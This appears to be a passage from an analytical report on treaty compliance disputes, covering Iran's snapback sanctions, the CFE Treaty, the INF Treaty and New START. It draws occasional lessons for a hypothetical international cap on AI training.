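The E3 had a better claim to trigger snapback because they had stayed in the nuclear deal. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. On 8 August the E3 (2025) warned in a letter that they would trigger snapback at the end of the month unless Iran accepted a diplomatic solution or an extension of the deadline. The British delegate said that to get an extension, Iran had to resume cooperation with the IAEA, address concerns about its stockpile and return to serious negotiations. On 28 August the E3 (2025) notified the Security Council.

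Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement on restoring inspections in Cairo on 9 September, but the E3 wanted Iran to act on it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions on the resolution put to the Council on 19 September. The resolution failed for lack of votes, so no veto was needed. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin on 26 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. France complained that Iran had not even made clear where its 450 kg of highly enriched uranium was. The E3 dated the return of the sanctions to 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September.

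Russia and China said that the UN sanctions had not returned. One of their objections, made in a paper circulated through the United Nations (2025), was that a complaint has to go through the deal's own dispute procedure before anyone can notify the Council. They also said that the E3 had forfeited the right to notify it by breaking the deal themselves, and they blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal.

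The text supports the Europeans on procedure. The resolution "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure, but the paragraph that starts the 30 days requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. The second objection is stronger. In October 2023 the Europeans kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift that month, citing Iran's violations, which Iran justified by its loss of economic benefits. Resolution 2231 does not require a complaining state to have a clean record, but after the deadline had passed there was still an argument over who had broken the deal first. A clean-record requirement might have made the process unworkable, because every notification would have started that argument.

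### Sanctions without a committee

Under snapback, no Security Council member could veto the return of sanctions, but members could still obstruct the monitoring of them, through the veto and the Council's habit of deciding appointments by consensus. The restored resolutions brought back a sanctions committee and authorised a panel of experts. A year later the committee had not met, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. It had no chair because Council members could not agree on one. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel, and on 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American resolution to renew its mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Eleven members voted for the resolution.

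Governments that accept the sanctions can still freeze Iranian assets and stop arms shipments under their own laws, and Britain insists that every United Nations member must do so. But Russia and China, two of the countries best placed to supply Iran, deny that the sanctions are in force, and no United Nations panel reports on who breaks them. If an agreement to cap AI training borrowed the snapback clause, it would also have to reinstate the inspectors and the monitoring committee automatically. Otherwise an ally of the violator could let the penalties formally resume and then block everyone appointed to monitor them.

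The return of sanctions did not restore inspections either. Iran ended the Cairo agreement in November 2025. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and renewed fighting soon undermined an American-Iranian memorandum signed that June. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Its inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but had seen none of Iran's other nuclear facilities since the June 2025 war, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The agency did not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant held any nuclear material.

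In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA could not account for the 60% uranium or rule out that Iran had diverted it. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return and might lead to a wider agreement, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors needed access to find out how much material Iran still had, but Iran replied that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened to attack. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that supported this condition and demanded a complete end to the fighting and convincing guarantees against new attacks, as reported in Profile's *Россия, Китай и Иран увязали возобновление проверок МАГАТЭ в Иране*.

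## The CFE Treaty and the parallel actions package, 2007–2023

The quarrel over who had broken the Iran deal first had a precedent in Europe. In December 2007 Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Russia and the members of NATO, the Western alliance, blamed each other. The NATO countries kept complying and proposed the parallel actions package, under which both sides would settle their disputed promises over the same few months.

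### What the treaty limited

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990 to make a surprise attack in Europe much harder. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The treaty set lower limits for ground weapons on the "flanks", near Norway in the north and around the Caucasus in the south. The parties exchanged detailed data every year and inspected one another's bases. In *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Graef credits the treaty with helping to destroy more than 70,000 weapons, but notes that some estimates are nearer 50,000.

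The Warsaw Pact had dissolved before the treaty entered into force in 1992. Six of its former members later joined NATO but still counted towards the Eastern total. (A training cap that gave each bloc a shared quota of chips would become outdated in the same way when a country changed sides.) The flank limits restricted where Russia could put forces inside its own borders while it was fighting in Chechnya. The parties relaxed these limits in 1996, but in *Conventional arms control*, Lachowski (2008) considers Russia to have been formally in breach of the relaxed limits since May 1999.

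In November 1999 all 30 parties signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul. It replaced the alliance totals with ceilings for each country, allowed new states to join, and required a host government's consent to foreign troops. It also loosened the flank limits on Russia. At the same summit Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002 and to give up bases in Georgia, including one at Gudauta by July 2001. The adapted treaty could not enter into force until all 30 parties ratified it.

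### Who had failed first

By 2007 Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan had ratified the adapted treaty, and Ukraine had only to deposit its papers. The 22 NATO members that belonged to the old treaty were waiting for Russia to keep its Istanbul promises before ratifying. *Russia Unflinching on CFE Treaty Suspension* (Boese, 2008) puts the remaining Russian forces at about 1,200 in Moldova and 200 in Georgia. NATO objected to them because neither host had consented. *The Future of the CFE Regime* (Rydmark, 2010) notes that Russia appeared to be violating the adapted treaty's rule on consent before the treaty had entered into force.

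Russia replied that its Istanbul promises were political and had no legal connection with ratification. According to Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the Russian general Evgeniy Buzhinskiy even claimed that President Yeltsin had never signed them. Russia had ratified in 2004 and complained that the old treaty was becoming worse for it every year. The old treaty defined the Western group as states that had signed or joined the founding treaties of the Western alliances, so Russia argued that NATO's new members had pushed the group over its limits. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO without any treaty limits, because the old treaty had no procedure for admitting new parties. Russia also objected to American plans to rotate troops through Bulgaria and Romania. The United States answered that the treaty allowed this if the host countries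 agreed and the group stayed within its limits.

Neither side's main grievance concerned a breach of the treaty in force. A state that declines to ratify a new treaty does not violate the old one, and Graef describes the Istanbul commitments as only politically binding. Suspension under Article 60 and countermeasures both require a breach, so neither side could easily show that it was an injured party. Russia's claim about the group limits came closest to doing so, but when Russia stopped performing the treaty, it cited "exceptional circumstances" affecting its security rather than a material breach by NATO.

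### Russia's suspension

President Putin said in April 2007 that Russia might suspend the treaty. Russia then called an emergency conference in Vienna, which ended in June without agreement. Putin signed a decree on 13 July, and in November the Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved the suspension by 418 votes to none.

Russia's suspension of the treaty took effect on 12 December 2007. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2007) announced that Russia had stopped supplying information and taking part in inspections, and that it would not be bound by any limits on its weapons during the suspension. The ministry said Russia had "no plans for their massive buildup" in the circumstances, but that later numbers would depend partly on whether its partners showed restraint. As a gesture of goodwill, Russia continued to give the other parties a summary of its total holdings.

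The ministry called the suspension a means of restoring arms control in Europe, and the president could reverse it quickly. Russia wanted the other parties to compensate it for NATO's enlargement, agree on restraint in stationing troops abroad, abolish the flank limits on Russian territory, bring the four new NATO members into the treaty, and put the adapted version into force without "artificial conditions". An injured party normally asks the violator to return to what both had agreed, but Russia was asking for a different agreement, since ending the flank limits would have meant changing the adapted treaty too.

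The CFE Treaty allows a party to withdraw on 150 days' notice but does not mention suspension. Anatoly Antonov, the Russian diplomat in charge of disarmament, defended Russia's suspension with the maxim "If the larger is allowed, then the lesser is permitted". Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov cited a precedent from 1870, when Russia rejected terms imposed on it after the Crimean War. On the day of the suspension, NATO (2007) called it a unilateral measure "not provided for under the terms of the CFE Treaty". McCormack (2007) took the same position for the United States in *Statement Regarding Russian “Suspension” of the CFE Treaty*.

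Suspension in some ways gave Russia more than withdrawal would have, although Russia's maxim treats it as simply a smaller step. If Russia had withdrawn, it would have lost its seat in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's forum in Vienna, and the old treaty offered no ready way to rejoin. By suspending, Russia kept the seat and a right to return when it chose, while the other 29 parties were still bound by their ceilings. NATO had political reasons not to challenge the suspension, because Russia seemed more likely to return from it than from withdrawal. In the spring of 2008, American officials were still discussing whether to declare Russia in noncompliance.

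### What the package offered

The United States developed the package between July and September 2007, consulting its allies and Russia, and presented it at a meeting near Berlin in early October. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *“Action for Action” on the CFE Treaty* reported the original dates. NATO published the main elements on 28 March 2008. Russia had proposed its own schedule in June 2007, which Lachowski reproduces. The two plans had similar end dates but differed over what had to happen first.

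| Issue | Russia's schedule | Parallel actions package |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Starts by 1 October 2007 and finishes by 15 June 2008 | NATO allies move ahead while Russia carries out agreed steps in Georgia and Moldova; entry into force by summer 2008 |
| Gudauta base, Georgia | No step | Russia hands it over, or reaches another arrangement with Georgia, by 31 December 2007 |
| Forces in Moldova | No step | Russia withdraws them, or joins a smaller international peacekeeping force, by 15 February 2008 |
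| Limits before entry into force | The adapted treaty applies provisionally from 1 July 2008 | NATO and Russia urge all parties to make a political promise to observe the adapted ceilings |
| Flank limits | End by 15 June 2008 | No promised change; Russia may raise them in a later review |
| Equipment levels | NATO countries adjust their holdings and ceilings during 2008 | A review after entry into force considers changes "where possible" |
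| New members | The Baltic states join the old treaty by 1 March 2008 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia publicly repeat that they will apply once the adapted treaty is in force |
| Foreign troops | Both sides submit a draft definition of "substantial combat forces" by 1 October 2008 | NATO and Russia develop the definition once they have agreed on the package |

The last row refers to NATO's 1997 pledge not to permanently station additional "substantial combat forces". Nobody had defined the phrase, and the United States maintained that the units it planned to rotate through Bulgaria and Romania were too small to count.

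NATO's statement did not name the allies that would begin ratifying. Boese describes a plan in which NATO countries would start their national ratification procedures, some of which could take several months, while Russia resumed its withdrawals. All the allies would try to finish ratifying once Russia had left or had reached a settlement acceptable to Georgia and Moldova. Arms Control Today's *The CFE Treaty and European Security* reported that the United States would let individual allies take some steps towards ratification but not complete it.

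### The problem of who moves first

Before the package, NATO had wanted Russia to withdraw first, and Russia had wanted NATO to ratify first. Each feared that the other would get what it wanted and then not do its own part. The usual remedy is to divide an exchange into stages, so that neither side gains much by cheating at any stage. NATO could start its parliamentary procedures when Russia started moving troops, and delay the last ratification until the troops had gone.

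This protected NATO better than it protected Russia. If Russia stopped withdrawing after an ally had begun to ratify, that ally could stop too, and one missing ratification was enough to keep the adapted treaty out of force. For the same reason, the early stages gave Russia almost nothing. It would not get a looser flank limit or a cap on forces in the Baltic states until the last of 26 countries had ratified. These included Georgia and Moldova, and NATO could not ratify on their behalf.

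Suppose the adapted treaty was worth 10 to Russia and the two garrisons were worth 8. Giving up the garrisons for good makes sense only if the chance that the treaty then enters into force is above 80%. If each of the 26 countries is 99% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is about 77%. The values and the 99% are invented, and Russia could have reduced its risk by sending troops back if ratification failed. Still, a promise that depends on so many parliaments has to be very reliable to justify an early concession.

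The political promise to observe the adapted ceilings was better designed, since it would have had some value as soon as the parties made it. Provisional application of the treaty would have gone further. Russia asked for this in June 2007, but NATO opposed it because Russia would have had much of the treaty's benefit with its troops still in place. Applying the treaty for a few months at a time, renewable only as Russia withdrew, might have resolved NATO's objection.

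If A and B were restoring a training cap, they could trade in smaller steps, such as one month's records from A's chips for one month's access to B's data centres. Each side would receive something useful at every step, and either could stop without losing much.

Eurasia Daily Monitor criticised the package from the opposite direction, arguing that its opening text already accepted outcomes short of full withdrawal, such as an unspecified arrangement between Russia and Georgia over Gudauta. In Moldova, the package would have legitimised a remaining Russian presence, possibly under the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), without settling its structure or duration. Russia had previously used OSCE rules to hamper missions in Georgia. The timetable also took account of Western parliamentary calendars, including the American one, which suggested to Moscow that NATO was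 in a hurry and would offer more if Russia waited.

### Why the package failed

Lachowski identifies the Istanbul commitments and the flanks as two obstacles the talks could not overcome. Russia said it had already met the Istanbul commitments that related to the treaty. It said its remaining troops, which were in separatist regions, were needed to prevent renewed fighting, and it would not leave Moldova before a political settlement there. Lachowski points out that Russia was itself preventing that settlement by supporting the separatists.

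Russia wanted its own flank limits abolished but those on Norway, Turkey and Georgia kept. General Yuri Baluyevskiy, the chief of the General Staff, told the Duma that removing the Russian limits was the first change a modernised treaty would need. NATO was willing to hear Russia's arguments after the adapted treaty entered into force, but in its March statement it described the existing treaty, "including its flank regime", as essential. NATO was therefore asking Russia to make its concession in Moldova and Georgia first and negotiate over the flanks afterwards.

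When NATO published that statement, the original dates for Gudauta and Moldova had passed, and the published version contained no new ones. Other disputes had made agreement less likely. RIA Novosti's *U.S. blocks Russia-NATO Council's cooperation program for 2008* (2007) reported Lavrov's complaint that Washington would not approve the council's plans unless every member promised to keep observing the CFE Treaty. In April 2008 NATO announced that it intended to invite Georgia and Ukraine to join. A leaked American cable from that spring, WikiLeaks' *Cable 08USNATO171* (2008), records that the situation in Georgia had "greatly complicated" arranging the next talks between Washington and Moscow.

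Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008, and Russia then recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. The package had required an arrangement that Georgia could accept for the base at Gudauta, in Abkhazia, but Moscow no longer regarded the territory as Georgian. According to Graef, work on bringing the adapted treaty into force stopped. But at an OSCE meeting the following year, nearly every speaker on the subject still wanted to work from the package, according to WikiLeaks' *Cable 09USOSCE151* (2009).

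Better sequencing can help two parties that want an exchange but distrust each other, but Russia probably did not want this one. During the dispute, it handed over two large bases in Georgia, at Akhalkalaki and Batumi, the second more than a year before the agreed deadline. It stayed only where it was supporting separatists. This fits Wilcox's conclusion that Russia gave up the treaty because it wanted to dominate its neighbours, increasingly through the presence and use of its armed forces. Rydmark also doubts that even an offer to abolish the flank limits would have brought Russia back, because Russia had too little to gain from the treaty.

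Some observers thought Russia was misjudging its interests. Lachowski cites a Russian analyst, A. A. Khramchikhin, who pointed out that Russia was not using its full quotas and that NATO was reducing its forces. Khramchikhin warned that without the treaty NATO could outnumber Russia by 10 to 15 times instead of two to three. But NATO's reductions made this danger seem remote, since Moscow could expect NATO to stay well below its ceilings whether or not the treaty survived.

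### Four years of one-sided compliance

On the day Russia suspended the treaty, the NATO countries announced that they would not respond in kind "at this stage". They supplied their annual data that same week but reserved the right to act later. Some allies then requested inspections in Russia to test the suspension, and Russia refused every request.

The allies' biggest loss was inspections. Baluyevskiy had complained that NATO states carried out 46 a year on Russian territory. At that rate, four years without them meant about 180 missed inspections. Meanwhile, the allies gave Russia their own data in four annual exchanges, from 2007 to 2010. Norway and Turkey also remained under flank limits that Russia was ignoring on its side of the border.

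The ceilings were less of a burden. NATO countries had about 64,000 limited weapons in 1999, while their national ceilings under the adapted treaty totaled about 80,000. Most had reduced their forces since the Cold War and had no wish to rebuild them. The United States could also respond within the limits. Soon after the Russian parliament voted for suspension, it emerged that Defense Secretary Robert Gates had frozen planned cuts in American troops in Europe.

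In return, the allies preserved the treaty among the other parties. Boese reported in 2008 that no other state, not even Russia's close ally Belarus, had followed Russia's lead. The remaining parties could still inspect one another and compare data. This mattered most in the South Caucasus, though the treaty was already weak there. Azerbaijan had exceeded its quota of 220 tanks by 99 and its quota of 285 artillery pieces by 71, and it used Russia's move as a pretext to suggest raising its limits. Armenia warned of a "domino effect". If NATO had stopped complying early, it would probably have been harder to object to such excesses.

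Continued participation also kept a forum open. In 2010 and 2011, as President Obama tried to improve relations with Moscow, the 30 parties and the six NATO members outside the treaty held new informal talks. The talks failed because the participants could not agree on the status of the conflicts in Georgia and Moldova.

NATO therefore gave up little by being patient, and its patience had some useful effects, but this did not restore Russian compliance. Moscow had badly wanted Washington to stay in the ABM Treaty during the Krasnoyarsk dispute. In the CFE case, it cared much less whether NATO kept observing limits that the alliance was unlikely to exceed anyway. If the violator of a training cap believed that the injured party would train much larger models without the cap, the injured party would have more influence by staying in, but it would also give up more.

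### Suspension towards Russia alone

On 22 November 2011 the United States stopped giving Russia its annual data and accepting Russian inspections under the treaty. State Department spokeswoman Victoria Nuland called this "some counter-measures" in a news report reproduced as Pentagon Brief's *US to cease observing arms treaty with Russia* (2011). In Verdragenbank's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the Dutch government, which keeps the treaty's official records, lists sixteen states with similar announcements. The United States would continue to meet all its obligations to the other parties, including the limits on its weapons.

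The allies could suspend some of the treaty's obligations towards Russia alone. A government can send data to 28 countries and withhold it from one, or admit Ukrainian inspectors and turn away Russian ones. But a government that exceeds its limit on tanks does so towards every party. The allies suspended the data and inspection obligations towards Russia but kept observing the limits until 2023. Their one-sided compliance therefore lasted four years for data and inspections and almost sixteen years for the limits.

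A training cap would allow the same division. If B broke a ten-party cap, A could stop showing B its chip registers and turn away B's inspectors, but still admit inspectors from the other eight parties. The measure would be weak if B had already stopped sending inspectors, which was roughly Russia's position.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russian MFA Press and Information Department Comment on the Decision* (2011) said there was "nothing dramatic" in the decision. Russia had not requested data from the other parties or inspected them since 2007, and the parties still exchanged some military information under other agreements. The Daily Signal, an American conservative outlet, called the measure "late and absolutely inadequate" because Russia had stopped meeting its obligations to all the other parties four years earlier. Russia's reaction supports the view that the penalty was slight.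 But the mildness had an advantage, since Russia did not retaliate and kept attending the Joint Consultative Group until March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea.

Kimball wrote on the day of the American announcement that the United States was responding to Russia's suspension, Russia had been responding to NATO's failure to ratify, and NATO had been responding to earlier disputes with Russia. For four years the NATO countries had in effect played generous tit for tat, but this could not end the series of responses because Russia had suspended deliberately, over something NATO was not ready to change.

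### The end of the regime in 2023

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended any remaining prospect that Russia would return to the treaty. Ukraine stopped implementing it at once. On 9 June 2023 Russia gave notice of withdrawal, citing NATO's enlargement, the failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and transfers of weapons, presumably to Ukraine. The withdrawal took effect on 7 November.

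Meanwhile, more countries had begun to suspend obligations towards a single country. Poland stopped performing many of its obligations towards Belarus in March 2023 because Belarus was supporting Russia's war, and Belarusian lawmakers said that Czechia had taken a similar step in August 2022. In October 2023, Belarus invoked Article 60 to suspend the treaty towards both countries, but promised to keep performing it towards the others. Poland formally objected. Each measure was limited, but it gave its target a reason to take another. Belarus suspended the treaty altogether in June 2024.

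On the day Russia left, the NATO countries announced that they would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary". They had told Russia in 2007 that the treaty did not provide for suspension, so they needed a legal basis outside it. In notes recorded in Verdragenbank's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Belgium, Denmark and Germany argued that the invasion and Russia's departure had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which they had accepted the treaty. Under the general law of treaties, this is a separate ground for suspension, so the three countries did not have to rely on a breach by a state that was no longer a party.

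The allies disagreed about how much notice to give. Bulgaria and Poland suspended immediately, with Bulgaria citing special urgency. France and the United States waited about 30 days, and Belgium and Canada waited three months. Germany and Denmark chose 150 days. Germany took that figure from the treaty's withdrawal clause, much as Russia had borrowed from the clause in 2007. Under a training cap, states that suspended at once could get well ahead of those that waited, since twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could complete about five runs of 10²⁶ operations in 150 days.

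The American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said suspension would remove "restrictions that impact planning, deployments, and exercises", according to PBS's *NATO freezes Cold War-era treaty after Russia withdraws*. The limits had evidently become a greater hindrance as NATO prepared to defend its eastern members. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2023) had argued two months earlier for staying with the treaty. France and Germany chose suspension over withdrawal so that they could resume implementing the treaty later. Several allies planned to keep implementing parts of it with like-minded partners and to conduct inspections outside it, so that their inspectors would not lose their skills.

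## The INF Treaty and New START, 2014–2026

While the NATO countries were withholding CFE data from Russia, the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, the agreement on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev had signed in 1987. The United States complained for four and a half years and then left the treaty. In 2023 Russia also stopped performing most of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. This time the United States stayed in, kept to the numerical limits and withheld roughly what Russia was withholding.

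### The missile and the counter-charges

The INF Treaty barred both sides from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It also banned their launchers. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and its Special Verification Commission, where the parties could discuss compliance, did not meet between October 2003 and 2016.

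The United States relied on secret intelligence when it accused Russia in July 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Ryan (2017), in *After the INF Treaty*, reports that American officials gave Moscow the coordinates of the tests, the designation of the launch vehicle and the names of the companies involved. They did not publish the evidence, and no American official publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. By then, according to press reports, Russia had equipped two battalions with it.

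Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had apparently disguised the programme. The treaty allowed tests of sea-based missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Russia launched the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 km, then launched the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 km. Each test could pass as legal on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. B could try something similar under a training cap by using the model produced by one permitted run as the starting point for another.

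Russia denied the charge and made three of its own. The first was that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Ryan, a retired American general, rejected this because a drone, unlike a missile, comes back. The second concerned new rocket boosters in the target missiles for American missile-defence tests. Ryan took this complaint more seriously because the treaty's exception for boosters covered only existing types.

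The third complaint was about the Mk 41 launcher at an American missile-defence site in Romania. On ships, this launcher fires both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States said the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk. Ryan replied that the treaty banned launchers separately from their supporting equipment, so missing software did not make the launcher legal. He suggested altering the launcher in a visible and permanent way.

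Ryan concluded that Russia had definitely broken the treaty if the press reports were right, but that the United States might have come so close to breaking it that the difference was negligible. The second claim goes too far, because Russia had tested and deployed a missile, while the United States had a launcher that it had never used to fire one from land. Still, Russia's complaint had enough merit to give it something to bargain with.

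### Acton's case for staying

Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, argued that the United States would help Russia by building the same sort of missile in response. The United States already had cruise missiles of that range at sea and on aircraft. Russia had complained for a decade that the treaty denied it weapons it needed, but it had not withdrawn, presumably because withdrawing would have hurt it diplomatically. If the United States left the treaty or began building banned missiles, Russia could deploy its own and blame the Americans. Acton also opposed retaliating through New START, because Russia might then stop the inspections and data exchanges that the United States relied on.

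Acton proposed making the Russian missile less useful. The United States was developing JLENS, a system of tethered airships whose radars could track low-flying cruise missiles. He wanted Washington to give Russia about six months to correct the violation, then test the airships in an allied eastern European country. If Russia deployed the missile, the United States could keep the airships there and add interceptors to shoot it down.

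Denial of this kind takes away the advantage a violator would keep after detection but imposes no further loss, so cheating can still leave the violator better off, as it can when the injured side only restores the balance. The violator also needs some reason to value the agreement, and Acton himself thought Russia was tired of this one. One of the airships broke loose in Maryland in October 2015 and drifted into Pennsylvania, and the programme soon lost its funding.

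Thomas Moore, a former Republican adviser on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, made the opposing case in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*. He argued that tolerating a known breach damages the credibility of arms control, and that even one missile is a serious violation when the limit is zero. He did not think the Krasnoyarsk radar showed the value of patience, because Moscow had probably wanted the ABM Treaty more than Washington did, whereas nobody could tell whether Moscow wanted the INF Treaty at all. Moore also reminded admirers of Reagan's diplomacy that Reagan had deployed new missiles in Europe while negotiating.

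However, Reagan could deploy those missiles without breaking a treaty, while Barack Obama, the president in 2014, would have had to break or leave one. Moore himself opposed cancelling the treaty "at present" because only the country with the banned missile would benefit. He wanted a stronger response than Obama's but didn't say what it should be. Both men wanted to stay in the treaty for the time being and doubted that Russia valued it much. If they were right, a threat to end the treaty was unlikely to bring Russia back into compliance.

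### From permitted research to withdrawal

The Obama administration relied mainly on diplomacy. In November 2017 Congress authorised $58 million for research on a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty banned. The plan was to stop before any flight test, but Ryan warned that even research could violate the treaty if it produced a missile, because the treaty banned possession as well as testing. Anatoly Antonov, by then the Russian ambassador in Washington, called the legislation "the first step of violation of the soul of the treaty".

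The following month, the Trump administration announced diplomatic, economic and military measures. American diplomats would keep seeking a solution, including through the Special Verification Commission. The Commerce Department restricted exports to two Russian companies, Novator and Titan-Barrikady, over their part in the missile programme. The Pentagon would study conventional ground-launched missiles within the treaty's terms, and would stop if Russia returned to verifiable compliance.

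This package needed no legal excuse, because the treaty allowed all of it, and the United States could easily reverse it. But it gave Russia little reason to comply. Russia would have had to destroy working missiles in return for the United States ending a research programme and lifting some restrictions on two companies.

On 20 October 2018 Trump said that the United States would leave the treaty. He mentioned Russia and also China, which had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned range. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to full and verifiable compliance. NATO's foreign ministers supported the finding. The deadline was shorter than the three months' notice in Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, although the United States has never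 ratified that convention. A worse problem was that Trump had already said the United States would leave, so Moscow had little reason to give up the missile, especially since one of the American reasons for leaving was Chinese missiles that Russia did not control.

In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the 9M729 missile's launch canister near Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 km. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could establish a missile's range by looking at it. On 2 February the United States suspended the INF Treaty and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. It cited a material breach by Russia as grounds for the suspension, but the withdrawal did not depend on whether Russia had violated the treaty. Putin announced the same day that Russia was suspending the treaty too.

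During those six months, the Pentagon began making missile components that it said the treaty would previously have barred. The treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the United States launched a Tomahawk from a ground-based Mk 41 launcher on an island off California, and the missile flew more than 500 km. The Pentagon said the Mk 41 in Romania had a different configuration, but the test made Russia's old complaint about it look more reasonable.

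### Russia's moratorium

When Putin suspended the INF Treaty, he promised that Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles on land unless the United States did so first. NATO dismissed the promise because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, which Russia still described as legal. In October 2020 Putin offered to keep that missile out of European Russia if NATO took reciprocal steps. To address each side's concerns, he also proposed that Russia inspect the Mk 41 launchers in Europe and that NATO inspect Russian missile facilities in Kaliningrad.

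The United States made a similar offer in January 2022. Russia could confirm that the sites in Romania and Poland had no Tomahawks if it gave the United States comparable access to two Russian missile bases. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Either exchange would have been a sensible set of parallel measures while the treaty was in force, because it addressed each side's strongest complaint without requiring either to admit a violation.

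American forces took a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines in April 2024. That November, Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025, the Russian Foreign Ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

Acton correctly predicted that leaving the INF Treaty would free Russia to deploy its missile openly. But Russia had already moved from testing to deployment while the United States was still in the treaty, so staying had not worked either. The best argument for leaving was that the United States wanted ground-based missiles in Asia, which would have been just as good a reason if Russia had complied.

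### Russia suspends New START

New START entered into force in February 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each side could inspect the other eighteen times a year. They also exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) counts 328 inspections and 25,449 notifications by February 2023, or almost six notifications a day.

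Both governments agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States gave notice that it wanted to inspect a Russian site, and Russia responded by temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection. Russia said American travel and visa restrictions were keeping its inspectors out. The United States answered that the exemption clause was meant for particular problems at particular sites, and that Russian inspectors were free to come. In November Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for complaints, four days before it was due to begin.

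In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in noncompliance with New START for refusing inspections and missing the meeting. Neither charge concerned the number of Russian weapons, and a spokesman said Russia needed only to admit inspectors and meet to return to compliance. Russia replied that concessions would be "unjustified, untimely, and inappropriate" until Washington gave up its hostile policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

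Putin announced the suspension on 21 February. The Foreign Ministry accused the United States of a material breach, an accusation Russia had not made when it suspended the CFE Treaty. It also said Washington was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine, and that this was a fundamental change in the circumstances in which Russia had signed. But Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits and to continue announcing missile launches.

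Part of the alleged breach concerned weapons that the United States had converted and then stopped counting, mainly 56 missile tubes on submarines and 41 B-52 bombers. *The New START Treaty* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, puts the resulting excess at 101. The United States rejected the charge. In July 2025, however, Congress provided $62 million for conversion work on the submarines' closed tubes from March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Reopening the tubes after the treaty expired would show that the conversion was reversible, but not that the United States had broken the treaty.

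New START allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice but, like the CFE Treaty, did not provide for suspension. The United States called Russia's suspension "legally invalid", which meant that Russia was still bound and that every notification it failed to send was a further violation. Accepting the suspension would have temporarily freed the United States from its own obligations to Russia. Because it instead insisted that the treaty was still operating, it needed a legal excuse for each duty it stopped performing.

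The United States chose countermeasures, which an American official said it could take "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves". It could probably also have treated Russia's refusal of inspections as a material breach and suspended only its own inspection duties. Choosing countermeasures kept its objection to the Russian suspension simple and made clear that it considered the treaty's limits binding.

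### The countermeasures of 2023

The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists the measures by treaty obligation.

| Duty | What Russia had done | What the United States did | What it still provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Refused the update due on 30 March 2023 | Withheld its own update from the same date | Published its overall totals on 15 May |
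| Notifications | Stopped sending them on 28 February 2023 | Stopped sending them on 1 June | Notices of missile launches and major exercises, under separate agreements |
| Inspections | Refused them from August 2022 | From 1 June, revoked inspectors' visas, rejected new applications and withdrew flight clearances | Nothing |
| Telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight | Refused to meet to agree which launches to cover | Provided none | Nothing |

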